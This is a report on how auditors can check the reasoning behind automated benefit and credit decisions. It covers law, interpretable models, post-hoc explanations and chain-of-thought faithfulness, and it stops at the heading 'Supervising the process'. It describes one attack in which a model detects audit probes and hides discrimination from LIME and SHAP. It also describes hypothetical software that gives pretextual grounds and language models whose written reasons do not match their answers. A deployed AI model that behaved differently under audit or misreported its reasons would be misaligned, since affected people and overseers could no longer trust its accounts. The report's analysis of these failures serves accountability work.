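# Verifiable reasoning in AI systems that must justify decisions to auditors

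## What auditors ask of an automated decision

A decision system has verifiable reasoning if an outsider can check the grounds for its decisions without taking the operator's word for them. This matters most where the law requires a decision-maker to give reasons. Government agencies and companies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a welfare benefit, a loan or a telephone contract. Somebody usually has the right to check the result, such as a supervisor inside the agency, a bank examiner, a regulator or an appeal judge. In this report, an auditor is anyone entitled to check a decision or a system against a standard.

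Some of this software applies rules that people wrote down. Other systems learn statistical patterns from past cases, and even their builders may be unable to say why one applicant passed and another failed. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write their answers one small piece at a time, add a further difficulty because they can supply fluent reasons for almost any decision on request. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several designs to make reasons checkable, but they disagree partly about what there is to check.

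### A benefits decision from San Diego

CalFresh is California's branch of the federal programme that helps low-income households in the United States to buy food. On June 30, 2020, San Diego County notified a man who lived alone that his CalFresh benefit would stop on July 31, because his gross monthly income was over the maximum for a household of one. He asked for a hearing on July 6. The county went on paying him while he waited, though he accepted that he might have to pay the money back, and the hearing took place by telephone on September 16. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, who translated the CalFresh rules into logic, reproduce much of the hearing decision, including the county's arithmetic:

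| Item | Working | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from a job at Target | $12.00 × 14 hours × 2 weeks × 2.167 | $728.11 |
| Unemployment benefit | $900.00 every two weeks × 2.167 | $1,950.30 |
| Total gross income | | $2,678.41 |
| Ordinary limit, one person | | $1,354.00 |
| Higher limit, one person | 200% of the federal poverty level | $2,082.00 |

Multiplying by 2.167 converts a two-weekly sum into a monthly one. The higher limit applies to households with what California calls modified categorical eligibility. The man's income was over both limits, and the state's hearings division held that the county was right to end the benefit.

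Nothing in the hearing decision indicates that a machine made the original determination. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that CalFresh uses both rule-based decision trees and mixtures of automated screening and caseworker judgment, and that the county must provide the same justification whichever it used. The case is useful here because anyone can check it by hand and it is easy to imagine software making the caseworker's decision.

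### Five questions about one decision

An auditor could put at least five separate questions to the county:

1. **Facts:** which facts did the decision-maker use, and were they right?
2. **Rule:** which rule did it apply, and in which version?
3. **Inference:** does the conclusion follow from those facts under that rule?
4. **Cause:** did the stated steps produce the decision?
5. **Integrity:** is the record the same one that existed when the decision was made?

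The inference is easy to check. The household's income of $2,678.41 is over the $2,082 limit, so the household is ineligible. But checking the inference doesn't show that the facts are correct. If the report of unemployment payments had belonged to another man with the same name, the comparison would have come out the same.

Part of what the county treated as fact was a forecast, which an auditor who only redid the sum would not have noticed. The county took the unemployment benefit from an official payment report dated June 11, which state policy treats as verified on receipt. But it estimated the man's earnings, anticipating 14 hours of work a week from what he had reported. He disputed neither figure. At the hearing in September, he said his unemployment benefit might end that month. The state's budgeting rules require counties to leave out income whose amount or timing is uncertain, but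 his remark did not help him because the county had to judge in June.

The man contested the rule that unemployment compensation counts as income. He testified that someone had told him it would not count. If that had been correct, his countable income would have been $728.11, well under either limit, and he would have kept the benefit without any change to the figures in the file. He lost because California's regulations list unemployment compensation as unearned income.

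A second uncertainty was which income limit applied. The county's worksheet gives the maximum as $1,354, while Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla use $2,082 when they work through the same case. The notice, as they quote it, refers only to "the gross income limit for a household of one", which could mean either. The household's income was over both, so the choice did not affect the decision. If the unemployment benefit had been $500 every two weeks instead of $900, the total would have been $1,811.61, over one limit and under the other, and the same wording would have left out which limit decided the case. Both limits also applied only from October 2019 to September 2020, so an auditor who looked up the current figures a month after the hearing would have tested the decision against the wrong ones.

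The cause of a decision is harder to see from the file. Suppose the county had bought software that scored every household for its likelihood of receiving an overpayment, stopped the benefit for those above a cut-off, and then filled in each notice with whichever legal ground fit. For this man the income ground fits. The facts and the rule are right and the conclusion follows, but the stated reason is not why the software picked him. One could say that he has no complaint, since he was ineligible anyway, but other people might. A neighbour with the same income and a low score keeps a benefit that the law denies her, and the next person above the cut-off may have an income close to the limit, so that the software cites a much weaker ground. An auditor could not discover this from the man's notice alone. The reverse can also happen. A caseworker who records that she applied the $1,354 limit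 to a household entitled to the higher one has stated the cause truthfully but applied the wrong rule.

The last requirement is integrity, which means that the record has not been altered since the decision. In September, the county's representative described at the hearing what the county had done in June. If an employee had changed the estimated hours in the file in August, the auditor would have worked from the altered number and could have found the facts, rule and inference all in order. Even an unaltered file can contain mistakes.

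### Justification, explanation and auditability

People use several words for what a decision-maker owes an auditor, often interchangeably, and much confusion in this field comes from that habit.

A **justification** states the facts and the rule that, if correct, make a decision lawful. An **explanation** states what actually caused the person or system to reach that decision. The income sentence in the San Diego notice is a justification. If the imagined scoring software had made the decision, the sentence would still be a sound justification, but it would fail completely as an explanation. A justification can also fail when the outcome is right. If the county had written that the man lived in the wrong county, the notice would have been defective even though his income still made him ineligible.

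The literature does not use the word "explanation" consistently. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla call the notice an "explanation", but they want to test whether it gives adequate legal grounds. They argue that legal reviewers look for grounds that a reader can trace to an authoritative source and contest before a tribunal, while most research on explainable AI aims for explanations that are faithful to a model's behaviour or easy to understand. They treat interpretability as necessary but not sufficient for accountability in legal settings. The example of the imagined scoring software suggests that sound legal grounds are not sufficient either if the auditor wants to know how the agency is really choosing people.

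**Auditability** is a property of both a system and the organisation around it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against a standard fixed beforehand, and auditability as a system's capacity to undergo one. According to the paper, this capacity depends on things like documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it works), and says a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". An agency that publishes its source code but discards the inputs to each case is transparent but hard to audit. An agency that keeps its code secret may be easier to audit, at least for an examiner who can rerun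 any case from stored inputs. The difference is in the **decision record**, which holds the inputs, rules, steps, versions and outcome that let someone reconstruct a decision.

An audit's credibility also depends on who does it. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to see an organisation's internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them differently and rarely publish the results. External auditors are independent, but they can examine only what the organisation lets them see.

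A language model can write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer, and researchers call this text its **chain of thought**. Given the San Diego file, a model might write that the household has one member, convert the two payments to monthly amounts, add them, compare the total with the limit, and conclude that the benefit should end. To a reader, this looks like a careful clerk's worksheet. **Faithfulness** is the degree to which such an account correctly describes the factors that produced the output and how they relate. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A model could faithfully write that it counted the man's age against him, which would be a true account of an unlawful decision. It could also write a correct income calculation that played no part in the result.

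### What the law requires in the United States

Each legal duty to give reasons or keep records covers only some of the five questions, usually for one kind of auditor.

In California, a county that grants, refuses, reduces or ends CalFresh benefits must issue a notice that states the legal basis, and the recipient can challenge the decision at a hearing. The notice covers the rule, while the hearing also covers the facts and inference, as it did in San Diego. Neither is meant to establish what caused the decision. If the decision is justified on income grounds, there is little reason at a hearing to ask what drew the county's attention to the case.

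US credit law comes closer to the question of what caused a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons for the denial or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the rule's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not, however, describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so an applicant given the reason "length of employment" knows which fact to check but cannot redo the calculation.

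Bank supervisors start with the model rather than the applicant. In guidance that set the pattern for American banks in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked them to document each model well enough for a newcomer to understand it and to submit it to "effective challenge" by competent people who did not build it. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a new version of its model-risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025, which takes effect on May 1, 2027 and explicitly includes models that use AI. In both countries, the auditors are the bank's own validators and the supervisor's examiners. They assess facts, rule and inference for the model as a whole by examining the quality of its data, the soundness of its method and its performance. This review gives a refused borrower no reasons and is at best indirect evidence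 of what caused a particular refusal.

### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the main source is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law, which must then provide the safeguards. Article 15 gives people a right to access their own data and, where such a decision has been made, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

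For years it was unclear how much a company had to tell people about the logic of an automated decision. The leading answer is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile telephone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for the logic, the agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it withheld the rest as a trade secret. The information it did provide made her look very creditworthy, so it could not explain why she had been refused.

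An Austrian court had already ordered the agency to explain itself, and the dispute that reached Luxembourg concerned how to enforce that order. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert would have added a list of scores from the same calculation over the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The Vienna court worried that a company could tell a person anything if she had no way to test it.

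The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means that European law requires an explanation of what caused the decision. If the real profiling differed from what CK had been told, the agency had to explain the real profiling. The Court did not use the expert's list to define this duty. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. In the San Diego case, the man could be told that an income $596.41 a month lower would have brought him down to the higher limit.

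This kind of answer helps a person decide whether to appeal, but it is weak evidence because a company could state it confidently and be wrong. The Court requires a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Member states may not adopt a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. An official auditor therefore does the stronger checking, while the affected person receives a readable explanation.

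Of the five questions, Article 15 covers cause, and it covers the facts because people can obtain their data and check them. It covers the rule only in the sense of the principles the company actually used. Whether those principles comply with benefits law, for example, is decided under benefits law. Article 15 does not guarantee that the person can retrace the inference, and neither it nor Article 22 includes a test of whether the record is intact.

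### The AI Act and its moving dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on "providers", who build AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. The duties are heaviest for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these systems by use, including credit assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also names access to essential services among the listed uses.

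*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring after sale or monitoring in use. For certain biometric systems, the article also prescribes minimum contents, such as the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for a benefits system, whose provider could arguably comply without storing the income figures and the version of the limit that the system applied to each household. The logs can help answer the questions of fact and cause, but Article 12 does not require that later changes to them be detectable.

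Two further duties serve the agency that uses the system. *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* (Holistic AI) requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Both articles bear on what caused an output, and they equip an internal reviewer to question it on any ground. Neither entitles the claimant to anything. How much of the evidence passes from the provider to the agency, or to an outside auditor, is a separate problem.

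The claimant's right is in Article 86. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, entitles a person adversely affected by a deployer's decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (critical infrastructure excepted) and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because the deployer need only have decided "on the basis of" the system's output, so it still applies when a caseworker signs the decision. It is available only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Explaining the system's role covers cause, and the main elements of a benefits decision would presumably include the facts and the rule, but the article does not mention inference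 or integrity.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but in June the EU adopted an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on July 27. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the sections of the Act that contain Articles 12, 13 and 14 now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those used for benefits decisions, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design does not change.

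Article 86 is in a chapter that was not postponed. Under the general rule in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it has applied since August 2, 2026, but it is doubtful that anyone can use it yet. It requires a "high-risk AI system", and the section that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed to December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market also casts doubt on its use, since the wording covers the whole regulation. The agency would probably raise both points against a claimant who invoked Article 86 today. For now, if the decision was fully automated, a claimant would do better to rely on the GDPR and the judgment in CK's case.

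## Readable models, and explanations added to unreadable ones

Anyone can read the CalFresh income test, and explaining its result takes one subtraction. The scoring software imagined for San Diego would be harder to explain, because it would have learned from past cases which households tend to receive overpayments. Developers have two broad options for making such a model checkable by auditors. They can use an inherently interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can read. Or they can use whichever model predicts best and then run a separate method to produce an account of each output, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation.

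Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Her opponents mostly accept that readable models are easier to audit, but they doubt that such models predict well enough, and they think a good explanation can make up for an unreadable model.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

Lenders have used scorecards for decades. A **scorecard** gives points for each fact about an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. Here is a small one with invented figures, for a lender that approves anyone with at least 110 points:

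| Factor | Points | Applicant | Score | Below the maximum | Below narrow passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | under 1 year 10; 1–5 years 25; over 5 years 40 | 8 months | 10 | 30 | 23 |
| Share of credit limit in use | over 75% 5; 30–75% 25; under 30% 45 | 82% | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Late payments in 2 years | two or more 0; one 20; none 50 | none | 50 | 0 | −12 |
| Length of credit history | under 2 years 10; 2–7 years 20; over 7 years 35 | 4 years | 20 | 15 | −2 |
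| Total | | | 85 | 85 | 29 |

This applicant is 25 points short, so the lender refuses her and has to state the principal reasons. If it compares her with the maximum score, the main reason is heavy use of existing credit, followed by a short time in her job. The last column shows the comparison with the average applicant who only just passed (33, 25, 38 and 18 points on the four factors). On that comparison, her short time in the job becomes the main reason, and her credit history is no longer a reason. The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one method of picking reasons, so two lenders with the same scorecard could send different letters. But anyone with the table can work out both sets of reasons, and can see that she would have reached 125 points if she had used less than 30% of her credit limit.

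The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each input a weight so that the weighted sum tracks the odds of default. Developers then scale and round the weights. Rudin warns that rounding tends to reduce accuracy and prefers algorithms that search directly for the best whole-number points. One of her examples uses only five items to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. Its totals run from −1, a risk of 11.9%, to 4, a risk of 95.3%.

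A **rule list** is a chain of if-then statements in which the first condition that a case meets determines the prediction. Rudin gives one that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising the share of past cases it gets wrong, plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

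**Generalised additive models** are more flexible. The score is a sum of one function per input:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function can be any curve, and a reader can plot it. For example, the risk from credit use might stay flat up to 40% of the limit and then climb steeply. A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a series of flat steps. The most common modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds each curve from many small decision trees and can add a few terms that combine two inputs. To explain one person's score, an auditor reads the height of each curve at that person's values, and the heights add up exactly to the score. A model with dozens of curves takes far longer to read than a table with four rows, though both are called "readable".

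### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a reader usually cannot tell where. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

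Rudin's other arguments are more practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their file. Her three-rule list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, and on data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of false alarms and missed arrests were similar to those of COMPAS. The COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh alongside it. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score leaves this out. With a readable model, they could see whether it was included.

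Rudin also thinks that readable models can usually match the accuracy of black boxes on data in tables with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find mistakes in the data, then fixing them. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how well readable models did on the same task.

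She acknowledges that readable models take more work to build, and that a company can hardly charge for each use of a three-rule list that anyone could copy.

### Three ways to explain an opaque model

Many lenders instead use models that people can't read. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient boosting, often with a post-hoc explanation, as the standard choice for highly accurate credit scoring. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before, so nobody can follow the sum by eye. Three kinds of explanation dominate, and all of them require only feeding the model inputs and observing its outputs.

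**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. For a refused borrower, they might show that, near her figures, a larger debt lowers the score and a longer credit history raises it.

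The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to predictions in 2017 under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have the person's real values and the others have reference values, such as the average applicant's. With n inputs, the share of input i is

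φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, one adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when i joins. The shares always add up to the difference between the person's output and the reference output. No other method of division does this while also treating identical inputs alike, ignoring irrelevant ones and adding up consistently when two models are combined, which is the main argument for using it.

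With two inputs there are only two orders, so the man's case in San Diego works out by hand. Let the output be 1 if his income is over the $2,082 limit and 0 if not, and let the reference be a person with no income. His earnings of $728.11 alone give 0. His unemployment benefit of $1,950.30 alone also gives 0, and the two together give 1. So the share of his earnings is

φ = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

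and the share of his unemployment benefit is ½ as well, although it was nearly three times as large. If the county had applied the $1,354 limit, the unemployment benefit would have crossed it alone and received a share of 1, leaving nothing for the earnings. The reference matters just as much. Against a reference person who earns $300 a month, the unemployment benefit again takes the total over $2,082 unaided, and its share goes from ½ to 1. Each calculation is correct. An applicant who receives only the final shares cannot tell which one the agency made.

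**Counterfactual explanations** avoid dividing up credit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2017 as a way to tell people why they got a decision, how they might contest it and what they could change, without opening the black box. The method looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different outcome. Formally, it searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

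λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ the desired output and d the distance from the real case x. A large λ forces the search to reach the desired output. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, so that a dollar of income and a year of age don't count the same.

The counterfactual for the man in San Diego is that he would have kept his benefit if his monthly income had been $596.41 lower. His income could have been that much lower if he had worked two and a half hours a week instead of 14, received about $624 in unemployment benefit every two weeks instead of $900, or lost his job at Target. The explanation based on losing his job is accurate, but no agency would want to include it in a letter.

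### What readability costs in accuracy

Researchers have compared simple and complex models for decades. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. It therefore recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, then trying additive models before anything more complex. Opaque models have improved greatly since Hand's finding, so recent figures matter more.

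The broadest comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess, with an untuned random forest (an average of many decision trees) fixed at 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full leaderboard of 99 entries as of October 2026. The last column below gives the average share of a method's error that switching to the best method on each dataset would remove.

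| Method | Readable | Elo | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | no | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned (gradient boosting) | no | 1,389 | 16.9% |
| XGBoost, tuned (gradient boosting) | no | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model, tuned | yes | 949 | 34.6% |

An EBM predicts nearly as well as gradient boosting. On the usual Elo scale, XGBoost's 116-point lead means that it beats the EBM about two times in three, by small margins. But Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on nearly every dataset. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables, many or all of them artificial, that then predicts from a new table without further training. This lead is recent. A tuned neural network called RealMLP topped the leaderboard published with *TabArena* (2025), but by October 2026 twenty entries ranked above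 it.

The gap is smaller on credit data. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Logistic regression averaged 0.715, CatBoost 0.750 and the foundation model TabPFN-3 0.764. A lender using logistic regression instead of TabPFN-3 would thus misorder about five more of every hundred such pairs, which would cost it money. However, the benchmark included no additive model, and on TabArena the EBM closes most of the gap between a linear model and XGBoost. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression got it almost exactly right. A bank can correct for that, but its auditor would have to check the correction too.

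Sometimes readable models are almost as accurate as unreadable ones. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a US health survey of 442,067 people to compare how well ten models identified those who had had a heart attack. The EBM reached an AUC of 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL and 0.8405 for logistic regression. The choice of inputs mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. Every model had scored around 0.89 until the researchers removed two inputs, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, which often follow from heart trouble and so reveal the answer. This fits Rudin's experience in New York, where examining the data closely helped more than changing the algorithm.

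Simple models do much worse on some other datasets. On one of the seven in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scores 0.701 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses, and XGBoost scores 0.716. On another, logistic regression scores 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. An ordinary decision tree reaches 0.932 on that same dataset, so the low score is due to the linear model, not to readability in general. An agency also could not adopt one readable model everywhere. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no predictions.

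Rudin's claim held up well against the black boxes of 2018 but is weaker, at least on average, against the foundation models of 2026. That average is a poor guide to any particular agency's data, so her milder proposal looks better, because it would make a developer report the accuracy gap between readable and black-box models on the actual task. Some tasks don't need a learned model, so they have no gap to measure. The law fixes the CalFresh income limit, for example, and the only learned part of the imagined system is its choice of whom to investigate.

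Readable models can also mislead. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes an additive model that shows no effect for race because a correlated input, such as zip code, carries the racial pattern. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a similar problem. Among people who had had a heart attack, the EBM identified 75.4% of the women and 89.0% of the men at the chosen threshold. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about four percentage points, because other inputs carried much of the same information. They then adjusted the remaining score for each sex, which reduced the gap to one point. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well on XGBoost. The readable model's advantage was that an auditor could inspect the edit.

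### Explanations that mislead

An auditor would have less reason to mind an opaque model if post-hoc explanations were reliable. One way to test them is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on their own EBM, where they could calculate exactly how much each input mattered overall. As they let SHAP use more samples, the correlation between its ranking of the inputs and the true ranking rose from 0.724 to 0.870, where 1 is perfect agreement. LIME's correlation stalled at about 0.63 however much computing it had, and only about six of its ten strongest factors were among the true ten (an overlap score of 0.45). These figures concern importance averaged over many people, so they don't directly measure how accurate the explanation given to a single refused borrower would be.

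Explanation methods also disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on tables, text and images, and found that the methods often differed on which inputs mattered most and in which direction. Of the 25 data scientists they questioned, 21 said they often met such disagreements at work. Most had no principled way to settle them, and many went with a favourite method. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) notes that even a single method can give two almost identical applicants very different explanations when the model gives them the same result.

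Explanations can mislead by design as well as through honest error. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could hide discrimination from both methods. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered cases, many of which look nothing like real people, such as a person with a full-time job and no earnings. The researchers trained a detector to tell real cases from altered ones. If the detector classified a case as real, their system decided it purely by race or, on a German credit dataset, by gender. Otherwise, the system used a harmless model that relied on an irrelevant input.

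Every real person thus got a biased decision, while the explanation methods mostly received the harmless model's outputs. LIME ranked race first for essentially everyone in the COMPAS data when it explained the undisguised biased model. When the model was disguised, LIME ranked the irrelevant input first and almost never ranked race first. The attack worked less well on SHAP, particularly when the harmless model used two irrelevant inputs. The attack proves that such fraud is possible, but not that any lender has committed it.

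A developer may not need to cheat to produce a convenient explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider cases where the giver and receiver of an explanation want different things, as a lender and a refused applicant do. The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. No single explanation of a complicated model is correct, so the lender can pick the most convenient one, and the applicant has no basis for calling it false. An agency that wanted to draw attention to the man's unemployment benefit could choose the $300 reference person without lying. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner with access to the model could test it for the property of interest and would hardly need the explanation.

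Correlated inputs make this worse. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), SHAP splits credit between a protected characteristic and its proxies based on how they correlate, which may bear little relation to what causes the output. An explanation that gives the protected characteristic little credit is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair.

### Whether the decision was wrong

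Someone appealing a decision wants to show that it was wrong, and even an accurate explanation may not help. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the model's decision from both the decision the applicant's data justified and the decision that would have been right given all the facts about her. They then ask what an explanation can prove about either kind of mistake.

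Suppose LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. This odd result suggests that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case, but it doesn't show that they are wrong for her, or by enough to change the result. A counterfactual is slightly more informative. If it shows that someone almost identical would have got the loan, and similar people deserve the same answer, then one of the two decisions is wrong, but it might be the other person's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a short rule sufficient to determine the model's output.

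They name other evidence that should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. Ordinary explanations don't supply this evidence. An applicant could show that a recorded fact was false and that the true value changes the outcome. She could present a further fact that the model ignored and that outweighs the rest. Or she could show that other models that fit the data equally well would have approved her, so her refusal depended on an arbitrary choice among models.

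The $596.41 counterfactual would still have been true of the rule and the figures on file even if the San Diego payment report had belonged to another man. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues more generally that counterfactuals are easy to produce but inefficient at revealing errors in data or computation. Baesens and colleagues similarly note that SHAP breaks down a prediction "be it right or wrong".

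Defenders of post-hoc explanation have reasonable answers to some of this. Slack's attack depends on altered cases that look fake, so an auditor who holds the model can test the model on realistic cases, or read the code and find the part that detects fake ones. An auditor with access to the model can also easily verify a counterfactual by submitting the changed case and seeing whether the outcome flips. A LIME weight has no such direct test, so a counterfactual is a firmer claim. Many people who receive a refusal only want to know what to do next, and a counterfactual may be enough for them.

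*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of attaching to each explanation a card that states what the explanation guarantees. It works out the mathematics for counterfactuals on loans and for SHAP in medical diagnosis. The SHAP card presents several explanations so that a reader can see how stable they are, and states whether the shares have any clear connection to the prediction, which is possible only if the inputs do not interact strongly. The man's two incomes interact about as strongly as possible, since neither crosses the $2,082 limit alone, so a card should carry a warning that his two shares of ½ mean very little.

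These answers help a bank examiner or a regulator much more than a claimant, because an examiner can rerun the model, change the reference and demand the code, while a claimant who has only a letter must trust whoever filled in the card.

### When the input is free text

Readable models need inputs that already mean something, such as months in a job or dollars of income, but much of a benefits file is prose. At his hearing, the man said that his unemployment benefit might end that month. A model could give points to single words, but "might end", "will end" and "did not end" all contain "end" and imply different things about his income. The meaning depends on the order and combination of words, which a sum of separate functions leaves out. Baesens and colleagues note that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, has performed excellently in credit applications that involve text,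 while simpler methods remained competitive on tables.

Rudin's team in New York faced this with the trouble tickets that grid workers had written by hand. Over many rounds of work, they turned the tickets and other records into meaningful inputs, and their most accurate models were short ones built on those inputs. A benefits agency could do the same by having a caseworker or a language model convert each remark into an entry such as "benefit ends in September: yes, no or uncertain", a step called fact extraction. The points table that uses these entries would be readable, but the conversion might not be. If the software recorded the man's remark as "no", an auditor could recompute every point and still not learn why it chose that entry.

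## Language models that write out their reasoning for review

A language model that turned the man's remark about his unemployment benefit into a database entry could also write down its reasons for the entry. For example, it could write that the entry should be "uncertain" because he said "might" and the file contains no letter ending his claim. An auditor can dispute each of those points, but couldn't if the model had written only "no".

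The main attraction of auditing a model's chain of thought is that written reasoning can handle prose as easily as numbers, and statutes, notices and hearing decisions are already in text. A reviewer can point to the step that went wrong. Because the model writes its steps before the answer, developers can train it to write better ones, and a supervisor can read them before anyone acts. These benefits depend on faithfulness, meaning that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. In experiments, models have given reasons that had little to do with their answers.

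### Supervising the process

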